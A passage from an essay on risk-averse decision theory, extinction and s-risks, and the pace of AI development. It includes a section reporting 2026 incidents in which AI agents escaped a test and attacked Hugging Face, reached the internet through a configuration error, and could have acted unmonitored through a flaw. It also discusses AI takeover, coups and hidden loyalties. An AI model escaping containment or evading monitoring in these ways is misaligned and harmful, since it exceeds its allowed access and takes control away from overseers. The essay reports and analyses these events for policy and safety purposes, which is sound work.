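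This is awkward for Pettigrew, whose argument is aimed at people who judge choices only by how good the outcomes are. They have no reason to prefer F, since E and F have equally good outcomes on every ticket. Pettigrew replied in 2023 that we must justify to other people the risk function we use, not the choice itself. He argues that morality settles the values and evidence settles the probabilities, but neither settles the risk function, so the people affected should have a say in it. Mogensen answers that this duty to others must still rest on something other than the goodness of outcomes. He also thinks it would be a poor excuse to tell Afryea and Beom-seok that E was the best choice by their shared risk function, when E would have tied with F under any risk function.

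Pettigrew's reply keeps his position consistent, but it reduces respect to a fairly weak requirement, because a person's attitude can shape the rule while the choice still overrides what that person wants.

#### People who may never exist

Judging an option separately for each person doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist. In Pettigrew's four futures, almost nobody who lives in one also lives in another. Mogensen holds that a person has no level of welfare in a future that doesn't contain them, so there is no way to calculate how good the whole gamble is for them. Some philosophers assign nonexistence a welfare of zero, which would avoid the problem, but he finds this as odd as giving logic a temperature.

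Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. Another option is to work out each person's prospects on the assumption that their population exists, and then weigh the possible populations against one another. Mogensen gives a counterexample to this method, which he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Two gambles differ only in that one adds a person with a life worth living in one of three possible states. With *n* = 2, the method scores the gamble with the added person at 4.56 and the other at 6.67, although nobody is worse off. Adding the person gives two states the same population, so the method combines them and applies the discount for risk twice.

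Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a related difficulty, a version of the non-identity problem. A couple can have a child now, who has equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or they can wait and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life and would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude to risk would favour having waited, and the bold child's would favour having taken the gamble, so whichever option the couple choose, they should have chosen the other.

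A natural repair is to judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen, but this has absurd results. Suppose a couple's child will face the same even gamble wherever they live, but would grow up bold in the city and cautious in the suburbs. The gamble looks better by a bold child's standards, so the couple should move to the city, even if life there is slightly worse for any child. Similarly, a government could make a dangerous AI policy look better by choosing one that also made the next generation more willing to take risks.

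Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem. He claims only that we should choose cautiously if every population that might exist would be cautious as a group. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious, and point out that the same puzzles arise if some are more cautious than others. Human attitudes are unlikely to stay the same for a billion years, particularly if people or AI systems can redesign them.

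### The two planets

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which the risk-averse rule itself gives strange advice, apart from any problem with deferring to other people's attitudes. There are two planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations turn into dystopias and a 70% chance that they all turn into utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With *n* = 2, civilisation on a single planet scores −2, so the rule slightly prefers an empty planet.

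Humanity can die out now, or wait and have a one-half chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet. Our own planet ends up empty either way, so waiting has no downside, and it may prevent a gamble that is not worth taking under the rule.

| Choice | Chance that the other planet is a dystopia | Empty | A utopia | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 30% | 0% | 70% | −2 |
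| Extinction later | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Extinction now is still the better option under the rule. Waiting halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia, but the rule weights an outcome by its rank as well as its probability. The weight on utopia therefore falls from 0.49 to 0.12, while the weight on dystopia falls only from 0.51 to 0.28.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the rule, but it shows that avoiding great risks is different from avoiding great suffering. Someone who wanted to prevent suffering would see a reason to wait, since people who survive may learn to prevent it elsewhere. Someone who follows Buchak's rule may not see one, and would have to explain why having a useful option later makes the future look worse.

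### Faster AI in the charity's place

No organisation could do what the Quiet End Foundation does. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that the movement will fail because every person would have to take part. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore expect any realistic means of extinction, including faster AI, to be less peaceful and more painful than the Foundation's.

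The charity lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, so a very small added risk of misery would cancel the benefit. Suppose faster AI raises the chance of extinction by the same 1 in 100,000, but also adds a one-in-a-million chance of lasting disempowerment among survivors. If one in 100,000 of those disempowerment cases led to long misery (this figure and the one-in-a-million chance are invented), faster AI would add 10⁻¹¹ to the chance of misery, ten times what the extra extinction removes.

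The table raises the probability of a miserable future by lowering the probability of the middling ones, and keeps Pettigrew's other numbers unchanged. Scores are again in millions of years of excellent life.

| Misery added through disempowerment | Net change in the chance of misery | Score at *n* = 1.5 | Score at *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the charity) | −1.01 × 10⁻¹² | +8.9 | +18.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹³ | −0.51 × 10⁻¹² | +1.4 | +8.2 |
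| 10⁻¹² | −0.01 × 10⁻¹² | −6.1 | −1.8 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | +8.99 × 10⁻¹² | −141.1 | −181.8 |

In the third row, the policy still lowers the chance of misery very slightly, but a risk-averse person rejects it because the reduction no longer makes up for the lost middling and happy futures. In the last row, the person with the higher *n* objects more strongly, so the aversion to risk that favoured the charity now counts against faster AI.

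A real acceleration policy might raise the chance of extinction by whole percentage points, which would prevent more misery than the charity does. But if the policy raised Pettigrew's 1% chance of extinction to 3%, then by the earlier break-even rule, a relative increase of only about 2% in *m*, the chance of misery given survival, would cancel the benefit.

We don't know whether faster AI would raise *m* by that much, or even lower it. But we can't apply Pettigrew's argument about the charity to faster AI without first establishing what AI would do to the survivors.

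### When no attitude to risk can justify the policy

For some policies there is no need to know how risk-averse anyone is. An option is dominated if it gives no better chance than another of reaching any level of value, and a worse chance of reaching at least one. An acceleration policy is dominated by leaving things as they are if it

- raises the chance of extinction,
- does not lower the chance of a long miserable future, and
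- does not raise the chance of a long happy one.

To prove this, rank the futures from worst to best as miserable, extinct, middling and happy, and write their probabilities as *p*ₘ, *p*ₑ, *p*ₒ and *p*ₕ. The chance of a future at least as good as extinction is 1 − *p*ₘ, which cannot rise because *p*ₘ does not fall. The chance of a future at least as good as the middling one is 1 − *p*ₘ − *p*ₑ, which must fall because *p*ₑ rises and *p*ₘ does not fall. The chance of the happy future, *p*ₕ, does not rise.

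With *u* for the value of each future, the risk-weighted score is

*u*ₘ + *r*(1 − *p*ₘ)(*u*ₑ − *u*ₘ) + *r*(1 − *p*ₘ − *p*ₑ)(*u*ₒ − *u*ₑ) + *r*(*p*ₕ)(*u*ₕ − *u*ₒ).

Every difference in value is positive, and *r* always rises with probability. The policy therefore does not change the first term, cannot raise the second or fourth, and must lower the third. The total falls whether the person choosing is cautious, neutral or reckless, and however large the values are. The result is the same no matter whose attitude to risk counts, so the dispute about the hikers and future people does not affect the conclusion for such policies.

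In an invented example, faster AI raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 12% and the chance of a long miserable future from 1% to 1.1%. The chance of a long happy future stays at 5%.

| Chance of a future at least as good as | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Long miserable | 100% | 100% |
| Early extinction | 99% | 98.9% |
| Middling | 89% | 86.9% |
| Long happy | 5% | 5% |

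The proof depends on how the futures are ranked. Someone who thinks an ordinary human future is worse than extinction would swap the two middle futures and count replacing a middling future with extinction as an improvement. The proof also depends on each kind of future having a fixed value. If faster AI cured diseases and made middling futures better without turning them into long happy ones, it would raise the chance of reaching some levels of value and would not be dominated. On the wide reading, the ranking has to reflect what happens to all sentient beings, so an extinction that leaves a suffering AI civilisation behind belongs with the miserable futures.

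The proof also doesn't cover a policy that lowers the chance of misery, so a risk-averse person might accept one. But extinction need not be their main reason. With Pettigrew's starting figure of 10⁻⁷, making misery among survivors just 1% less likely lowers the chance of a long miserable future by about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times as much as the charity in his example does. Anyone who believed that faster AI did this could favor it for making the future safer, and still regret the added extinction risk.

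### If faster AI makes the best future more likely

Supporters of faster AI usually deny the last of the three conditions. They expect advanced AI to make a long happy future more likely by curing diseases and ending poverty. If they are right, the policy is not dominated, and people's attitudes to risk matter again.

Suppose a policy raises the chance of a long happy future by a small amount *g* and the chance of a long miserable one by a small amount *d*. Assume, with Pettigrew, that the two are equally far from extinction in value, that misery is unlikely to start with, and that the middling futures are worth so little by comparison that one can ignore them. The gain in the risk-weighted score is then proportional to *n* × *p*ₕⁿ⁻¹ × *g*, and the loss to *n* × *d*. The policy is acceptable only if

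*g* ÷ *d* > (1 ÷ *p*ₕ)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Chance of a long happy future now | Required *g* ÷ *d* at *n* = 1 | At *n* = 1.5 | At *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

A risk-neutral person accepts the policy if it adds more happiness than misery. A risk-averse person demands more, but how much more depends mostly on how good the outlook already is. Someone with an *n* of 2 who accepts Pettigrew's figure of 1 in 100,000 for the chance of a happy future would reject a policy that raised that chance by a thousand times as much as it raised the chance of a miserable one. If the same person thought the chance of a happy future was already 50%, they would accept a policy that raised it by three times as much.

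The table applies to small changes, and the required ratio is somewhat lower for a large gain. If faster AI doubled the chance of a happy future from 1% to 2%, a person with an *n* of 2 would require a ratio of about 67 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, because each added percentage point counts for more as a happy future becomes more likely. For the same reason, an optimist and a pessimist can disagree about whether to adopt a policy even if they are equally averse to risk and agree on how much it would change each probability.

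## Test the argument for an early, smaller AI disaster

Some people who fear advanced AI hope for a "warning shot" first, an AI failure bad enough to frighten governments but limited enough for the world to recover. Governments would then restrain AI before anyone built a system that could do permanent harm. If this is right, someone who wants to avoid a long miserable future might welcome the smaller disaster, or even a policy that brought it forward.

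Almost everyone would survive such a disaster, so it would affect the chance of a long miserable future mainly through what the survivors do afterwards. They might become more careful, but they might also become more afraid of one another.

### Learning from harm and wanting it

People who talk hopefully about warning shots may mean that we should learn from failures that happen anyway. They may instead mean that developers should release AI systems early, so that faults appear while the stakes are low. Or they may mean that a disaster would be welcome, and perhaps worth hastening.

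The case for learning from AI failures is strong, and accepting it doesn't require being glad that they happened. Much of the worry about AI systems escaping or deceiving people began as theory. After a real failure, engineers can study the records step by step and try to reproduce what went wrong. Officials also have more concrete evidence than a forecast.

Altman argued in his 2023 essay that early release lets people adapt to each model and lets developers fix what goes wrong. Millions of users do find faults that a few hundred testers miss. But they can only find faults that a weak system shows openly, so they would miss the danger in a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Early release also does not require faster development, because a company can release each model promptly and still take its time over the next one.

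Wanting a disaster is much harder to defend. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects ever hoping for one, because safety work is meant to prevent disasters. The people who would die in it have not agreed to serve as a warning. No one can choose a disaster's size, so a person who helped a small one along would be counting on AI to get out of control by just the right amount. If the public found out that someone had done this, it would probably blame the people who warned about AI more than AI itself.

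In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Tomasik asks what would follow if catastrophes turned out to improve the long-run future. He concludes that we should still never support them, because so many other people care about preventing them, and we could look for improvements that everyone can accept.

### When a disaster would help

A disaster can make the future safer only if people notice it, explain it correctly, and then adopt lasting rules early enough to matter.

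There may be little warning to notice. One participant in the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* argues that very few AI systems would be able to do frightening damage but unable to take over. Another replies that this is plausible only if the warning has to be as dramatic as an AI seizing a country, since a much weaker system could kill many people or just scare them. The reply has held up better because, as *Preparing for a warning shot* points out, AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, which makes a system more likely to misbehave visibly before it can take over.

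The essayist Gwern argues that calling a failure a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition nothing terrible has happened, so a sceptic can call the failure a minor bug that someone has already patched. An event that leaves no room for doubt may come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as one that makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One researcher said that an AI taking control of a data centre would change their mind, but the post suggests it would probably be too late by then.

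Good rules also need preparation. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a disaster would lead governments to stop the race only if people were already worried about superintelligence. That seems right, since officials in a crisis tend to use whatever plans already exist.

Faster AI makes the last condition, enough time, harder to meet. Suppose AI that can cause a limited disaster would become unstoppable once it could handle tasks 64 times as long, and a country needs 30 months to pass a law and train inspectors (both figures are invented). If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current rate, the six doublings would take about 22 months and the inspectors would arrive too late. If each doubling took seven months, the country would have 42 months, a year more than it needed.

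Faster AI brings both the warning and the danger sooner, and it leaves people less time to prepare before the warning. Speed would help only if Altman were right that an early start makes the later stages slower, which now looks doubtful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its AI agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate harm was limited, but that the same behaviour could have done much more harm in a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The attack is the best test so far of whether such warnings work.

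People noticed the attack, but slowly and incompletely. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later. California sued OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had by then published 27 cases of lost control, while the state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80. Not all of those cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

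The explanation is still in dispute. California's attorney general blames a company culture that puts growth before safety, while OpenAI says every major laboratory faces the same problem. Penalties against one company would fit the first explanation, but the second would require rules that cover all of them. Outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

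#### What the companies changed

In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development for safety reasons.

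The attack was only part of the reason. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The company had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, at which OpenAI's own safety framework already committed it to pausing. A measurement and a rule written in advance therefore helped produce the kind of response that people expect from a disaster, and neither depended on anyone being harmed. But a company can withdraw a voluntary rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had rolled back its own commitment to pause.

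The August measures did not stop another OpenAI research model from exploiting a configuration error and reaching the internet on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times'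 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Some changes outlasted the pauses. By mid-November OpenAI said it monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Zvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

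This is real progress, though it falls short of the access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before it can talk in any depth with employees the company hasn't approved. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangement over time, but it isn't obliged to.

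#### What governments changed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, members of Congress from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. The July attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill seems not to cover the kind of failure that prompted it.

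Another bill would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 to 60 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review might catch a dangerous model before the public could use it, but it would help less if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it.

Voters seem to have noticed AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the clearest results were more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which may slow the growth of computing power but won't improve supervision of AI agents. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)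 described federal safeguards as a task for the next Congress, which would have to overcome President Trump's resistance.

Nearly five months had passed since the attack, long enough at METR's rate for the length of task that AI can manage to grow by a factor of about two and a half. A supporter of the warning argument could say that the July attack was too mild, and that a deadlier one would have produced a law by now. A deadlier attack might have done so, but the law would not necessarily have been a good one.

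### Air crashes, Covid-19 and Sputnik

Air travel is the best example of people learning from disasters. After a serious crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, works out what failed and recommends changes. Aircraft carry recorders that help investigators, and airlines lose customers if flying seems dangerous. Investigators have also had decades of separate crashes to study, none of which ended air travel. AI companies have no equivalent of the board, and outsiders investigate on terms the companies set.

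Covid-19 killed far more people than any crash, but people learned less from it. Experts still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal, which would justify stricter control of the wildlife trade, or from a laboratory, which would justify stricter control of virus research. So even after millions of deaths, people don't agree on what to reform.

A shock can also speed up the thing people fear. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how the Soviet satellite Sputnik set off the space race in 1957. Americans had heard about earlier Soviet weapons without much alarm. Sputnik hurt nobody, but a satellite overhead made them imagine one carrying nuclear warheads, and the United States competed harder.

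Something similar may be happening with AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips prompted a push in Congress for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Crowell & Moring think Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats. If it does, lawmakers will have responded faster to fear of a rival country than to AI agents that escaped their developer.

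### How a disaster could make misery more likely

A limited disaster would be terrible for its victims, and it may also affect the distant future. Some longtermists have thought that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction with its long-run prospects relatively unchanged, a view that GiveWell (2015) associates with Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, among others. Tomasik's essay gives good reasons to doubt this. He compares a catastrophe to rolling the dice again on how society develops, and thinks today's world is humane enough by historical standards that we have more to lose than to gain.

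His main worry is war. He argues that war tends to speed up technology, make governments more willing to take risks to get it first, and leave them too hostile to cooperate. He points to nuclear weapons, which the United States first built during the Second World War and which India and Pakistan sought after conflicts with their neighbours. He guesses that such a race to build AGI might lead to 10% to 1,000% more expected suffering than a cautious and cooperative approach. The range is too wide to use in a calculation, but the mechanism is plausible.

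An AI disaster could easily set off such a race. For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who. If an AI that escaped from an American laboratory shut down Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident, and might not believe what it was told.

Hostility also prevents bargains that would have reduced suffering. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control. Suppose one country wants to settle space and another mainly wants no digital minds to suffer there. They could agree to use only workers that don't suffer. The first country would give up little, and the second would get nearly all it wanted. After a war, neither would trust the other to keep the agreement.

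Within a country, an emergency power to take over AI systems is far more dangerous than a power to shut them down, which is fairly safe if officials don't use it only against their opponents. After a disaster, a government could bar the public from advanced models and move development into secret military projects, and frightened citizens might welcome this. That would give a small group the kind of lead it needs for lasting rule. Tomasik also thinks that people living in fear or hardship care less about others' suffering, especially that of computer programs.

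He considers two ways a disaster might help. The shared danger might lead countries to cooperate, as two hostile groups of campers did in the 1954 Robbers Cave study when they faced problems that neither could solve alone. Disaster might also make people take suffering more seriously. But he calls the first idea extremely speculative, and he thinks harm more often leads to further harm. For example, countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War, but that war would not have happened without the First.

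In 2015 Tomasik became less confident that preventing non-AI catastrophes serves the goals of people who care only about reducing suffering, because some of these catastrophes, such as an engineered plague, might cause human extinction. His view on AI didn't change, because an AI that killed humanity could go on to spread suffering.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how these effects combine. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 60% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. A disaster would then lead to good, timely rules in about 13% of cases. If such rules halved the chance of a long miserable future, they would lower it by an average of about 6.5% of its original value. But if the disaster led to a hostile race or a seizure of power in another 30% of cases, and this raised the chance by a quarter, the average increase would be 7.5%, and the disaster would do slightly more harm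 than good. If each condition instead had a 70% chance, good rules would follow in 24% of cases and the disaster would help on balance, not counting the people it killed. Governments could improve the odds of good rules without a disaster, for example by setting up an independent board to investigate AI failures and giving it access to companies' records before the next failure.

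## Compare speed and delay with direct measures

Someone who wants above all to avoid a long miserable future can work on its causes instead of changing when advanced AI arrives. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to Pettigrew that even people with this priority don't have to hasten extinction. They can work against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty, which would also help people alive now. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to achieve any given cut in the risk of misery by making decent futures more likely than by making extinction more likely.

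### The same cut in risk by two routes

With the earlier invented figures of a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of misery given survival, the overall chance of a long miserable future is 0.90%. A direct measure that cuts the chance of misery given survival by a twentieth, to 0.95%, lowers the overall chance to 0.855%. To get the same result through extinction, the chance of extinction would have to rise by 4.5 percentage points, to 14.5%.

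| | No change | Direct measure | More extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding a long miserable future | 99.1% | 99.145% | 99.145% |
| Chance of a future better than extinction | 89.1% | 89.145% | 84.645% |

Even the most cautious person should reject more extinction here, because it is a dominated option. Of every hundred futures it prevents, 99 would not have been miserable. Like the earlier break-even rule, the 4.5 points don't depend on how likely misery is.

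All this assumes that an ordinary human future is better than none. Someone who thinks ordinary history is worse than extinction could accept the arithmetic and still prefer extinction. On the wide reading, though, extinction is even less effective at preventing vast suffering. If four in five extinctions left an AI civilisation behind, and that civilisation was as likely as surviving humans to cause vast suffering, the chance of extinction would have to rise by 22.5 percentage points to match the direct measure.

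Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider the reply that the threats are hard to eliminate and may come back, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a serious problem because a law that prevents dictatorship for a century does little about the next billion years. DiGiovanni suggests looking for things that people can still influence and that will then stay fixed for a very long time. Direct measures are therefore most valuable just before something becomes permanent. They don't have to remove every threat, since halving a threat that makes up a tenth of the danger would cut the total by a twentieth. In the earlier illustration, the best possible delay, 13 years, lowered the risk by only 7%. A direct measure that lowered the risk by 7% at once would do as well without the wait, but nobody has shown that any measure can.

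### Checks on who commands powerful AI

Each of the three routes to a coup in *AI-enabled coups* suggests a check. Developers could train government AI systems to obey the law instead of an individual. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and legislatures and courts could have AI as capable as the executive's. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson discusses using AI to preserve checks and balances. An AI that examined every order to an automated army could keep up with a coup that moved too fast for a court.

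DiGiovanni cites research showing that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. People who would enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually good at gaining power. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) mentions proposals to keep such people out of office, and even to select against the traits genetically. But whoever did the screening would hold great power, so limits on every leader seem safer than trying to pick good ones.

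The evidence that these checks would work is indirect. Divided authority has often restrained human rulers, but nobody can yet test it against a real attempt to seize power with advanced AI.

### Precautions for digital minds

Knutsson considers the ability to create vast numbers of new beings a basic risk factor for s-risks. If the number of beings stays fixed, their lives can still be horrible, but only so many can suffer. A simple precaution would therefore be to cap how many copies of a possibly sentient system anyone may run. A cap would limit the damage even if nobody knows whether the system suffers, whereas requiring developers to show that their systems don't suffer would need a test that doesn't exist.

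Deciding what the cap covers is the hard part, because a broad cap would stop much ordinary AI business and a narrow one would miss minds that people create by accident.

Campaigning for concern about digital minds can also backfire. DiGiovanni warns that a civilisation that values such lives may create far more of them. To use invented numbers, if a careless society runs a billion digital minds and 10% have miserable lives, it has 100 million miserable minds. If a caring society runs 20 billion and only 1% have miserable lives, it has 200 million. Campaigners who mainly want to prevent suffering should therefore ask for restraint in creating digital minds as well as kindness towards them.

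### Research on AI conflict and near misses

DiGiovanni thinks the worst outcomes may be easier to prevent than misalignment in general, because developers would need to steer only a few features of an AI's preferences. Some researchers are looking for safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of delegating decisions to AI systems that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. For example, two countries might instruct their AI systems to settle a failed negotiation by simulating a war and accepting the result. Each country would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, but nobody would suffer in the fighting, as long as the simulated soldiers had no experiences.

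Researchers can also study whether training makes systems spiteful. Evolution produced vengeful humans, and some forms of AI training might favour the same trait. A system can learn this trait from human writing too, and DiGiovanni gives Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot as an example. Developers can test their existing models for threats and revenge.

Most of this work is still theoretical, and it assumes that advanced AIs will bargain roughly as game theorists expect. One advantage is that it changes few things besides the danger it is meant to reduce, whereas alignment research has wider effects.

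### Agreements between states

Bostrom warns that an international pause could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by cheating, whatever the others do. Accusations of cheating could also start a conflict.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspections need to be. Suppose a country gains 10 units if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it (these figures are invented). It will comply as long as the chance of being caught is above 25%. If cheating undetected would instead bring a decisive military lead worth 300 units, that chance would have to be above about 91%. An agreement is therefore easier to enforce while AI is still far from giving anyone such a lead. Inspectors would probably find hardware more reliably than research, because large data centres are harder to hide than a small team working on better methods.

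Work to prevent war would make agreements easier to reach. Knutsson suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that relieve their suffering and strengthen their defences, so that aggressors gain less. Such help might prolong a war, so its value depends on the case.

### Which measures need time

| Measure | What works at any pace | What needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on command of AI | Shared authority, records of orders, security against theft | Methods for finding hidden loyalties |
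| Precautions for digital minds | A cap on copies | A way to tell whether a system suffers |
| AI conflict and near misses | Tests of existing models for spite and threats | Reliable bargaining methods and fallback goals |
| Agreements between states | Talks, and counts of chips and data centres | Trust, trained inspectors, ways of monitoring research |

Speeding up AI mainly harms the work in the last column. Delay helps that work only if someone is doing it, so a government that pauses AI without funding the research gains much less. The first column is worth pursuing even if nobody can change the pace of AI.

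DiGiovanni also discusses broader measures, such as reducing political polarisation and making democracies more stable. These could help against unforeseen dangers, but they work slowly, so they are most useful if nothing irreversible happens soon. At the present pace of AI, depending on them alone would be risky.

### How different moral views rank the options

People who agree on every prediction can still rank the options differently. The table below uses invented probabilities and the direct measure described above. In it, acceleration slightly raises the chances of extinction and misery but also raises the chance of a flourishing future. Delay makes extinction less likely and leaves the chance of misery given survival at 1%.

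| Option | Extinction | Long misery | Flourishing | Total utilitarian's score | Risk-averse score | Suffering-focused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 0.90% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 11% | 0.93% | 10.2% | +0.17 | −0.02 | −2.8 |
| Delay | 9% | 0.91% | 10.11% | +0.10 | +0.003 | −0.9 |
| Direct measure | 10% | 0.855% | 10% | +0.045 | +0.09 | +4.5 |

Each score is the change from the first row. A flourishing future counts as 100, a long miserable one as −100 and everything else as zero. The risk-averse score uses Buchak's rule with *n* = 2, and the suffering-focused score gives misery a hundred times its usual weight.

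A **total utilitarian** adds up everyone's well-being, giving happiness and suffering equal weight. With these numbers, that view ranks acceleration first, delay second and the direct measure third. Acceleration comes first only because we assume it raises the chance of flourishing. If it left that chance at 10%, it would come last in all three columns.

The utilitarian case for delay is that it prevents extinction. But Barnett, in *The standard case for delaying AI*, compares AIs replacing humanity to one generation succeeding another, and thinks we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse. A utilitarian who agreed would see less reason to delay AI and more reason to improve the lives of whatever minds exist.

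A risk-averse person who otherwise shares the utilitarian's values strongly prefers the direct measure, because it reduces the chance of the worst outcome. To this person, delay is only slightly better than doing nothing, and acceleration is worse than doing nothing, even though it raises the chance of a happy future more than the chance of a miserable one.

A **suffering-focused** thinker cares much more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. DiGiovanni describes views on which a much larger amount of good can make up for extra suffering, and stricter ones on which nothing can make up for extreme suffering. On both kinds of view, the direct measure ranks first here. Delay is slightly harmful on these views because it lets more people survive and a few of the added futures are miserable, but that harm would disappear if people used the delay to make misery among survivors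 just 1.1% less likely.

Someone who cares mainly about **people alive now** needs a different calculation, because most of a billion-year future doesn't count. In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. Risk aversion makes the best wait somewhat longer, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years of life is worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. Using this curve in his simplest calculation would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%.

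Barnett thinks that speed is better for people alive now if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and that delay makes sense if it is above about 50%. Self-interest doesn't always favour speed. Häggström, who is 58, worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. Direct measures that don't slow AI down should also appeal to people who expect to live for centuries, because they would live under a lasting dictatorship for much longer.

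### Imposing risks on people who cannot consent

Knutsson compares options by asking who bears a risk, who benefits, who decides and whether the people at risk consent, rather than by adding up good and bad. For example, driving fast to take an injured stranger to hospital slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if it saves the stranger from chronic pain, but wrong if it only intensifies someone's pleasure. Knutsson calls the extra pleasure a pure benefit, because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

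By this standard, speeding up AI to reach a utopia looks especially hard to justify. The people in a miserable future would probably not be the people who would have lived in the utopia, so some would risk extreme suffering purely for the benefit of others, and none of them could consent. Speeding up AI to cure the sick is easier to defend because it reduces suffering. But the people deciding would be among those who benefit, while future people would bear much of the risk. Knutsson also counts this against a policy.

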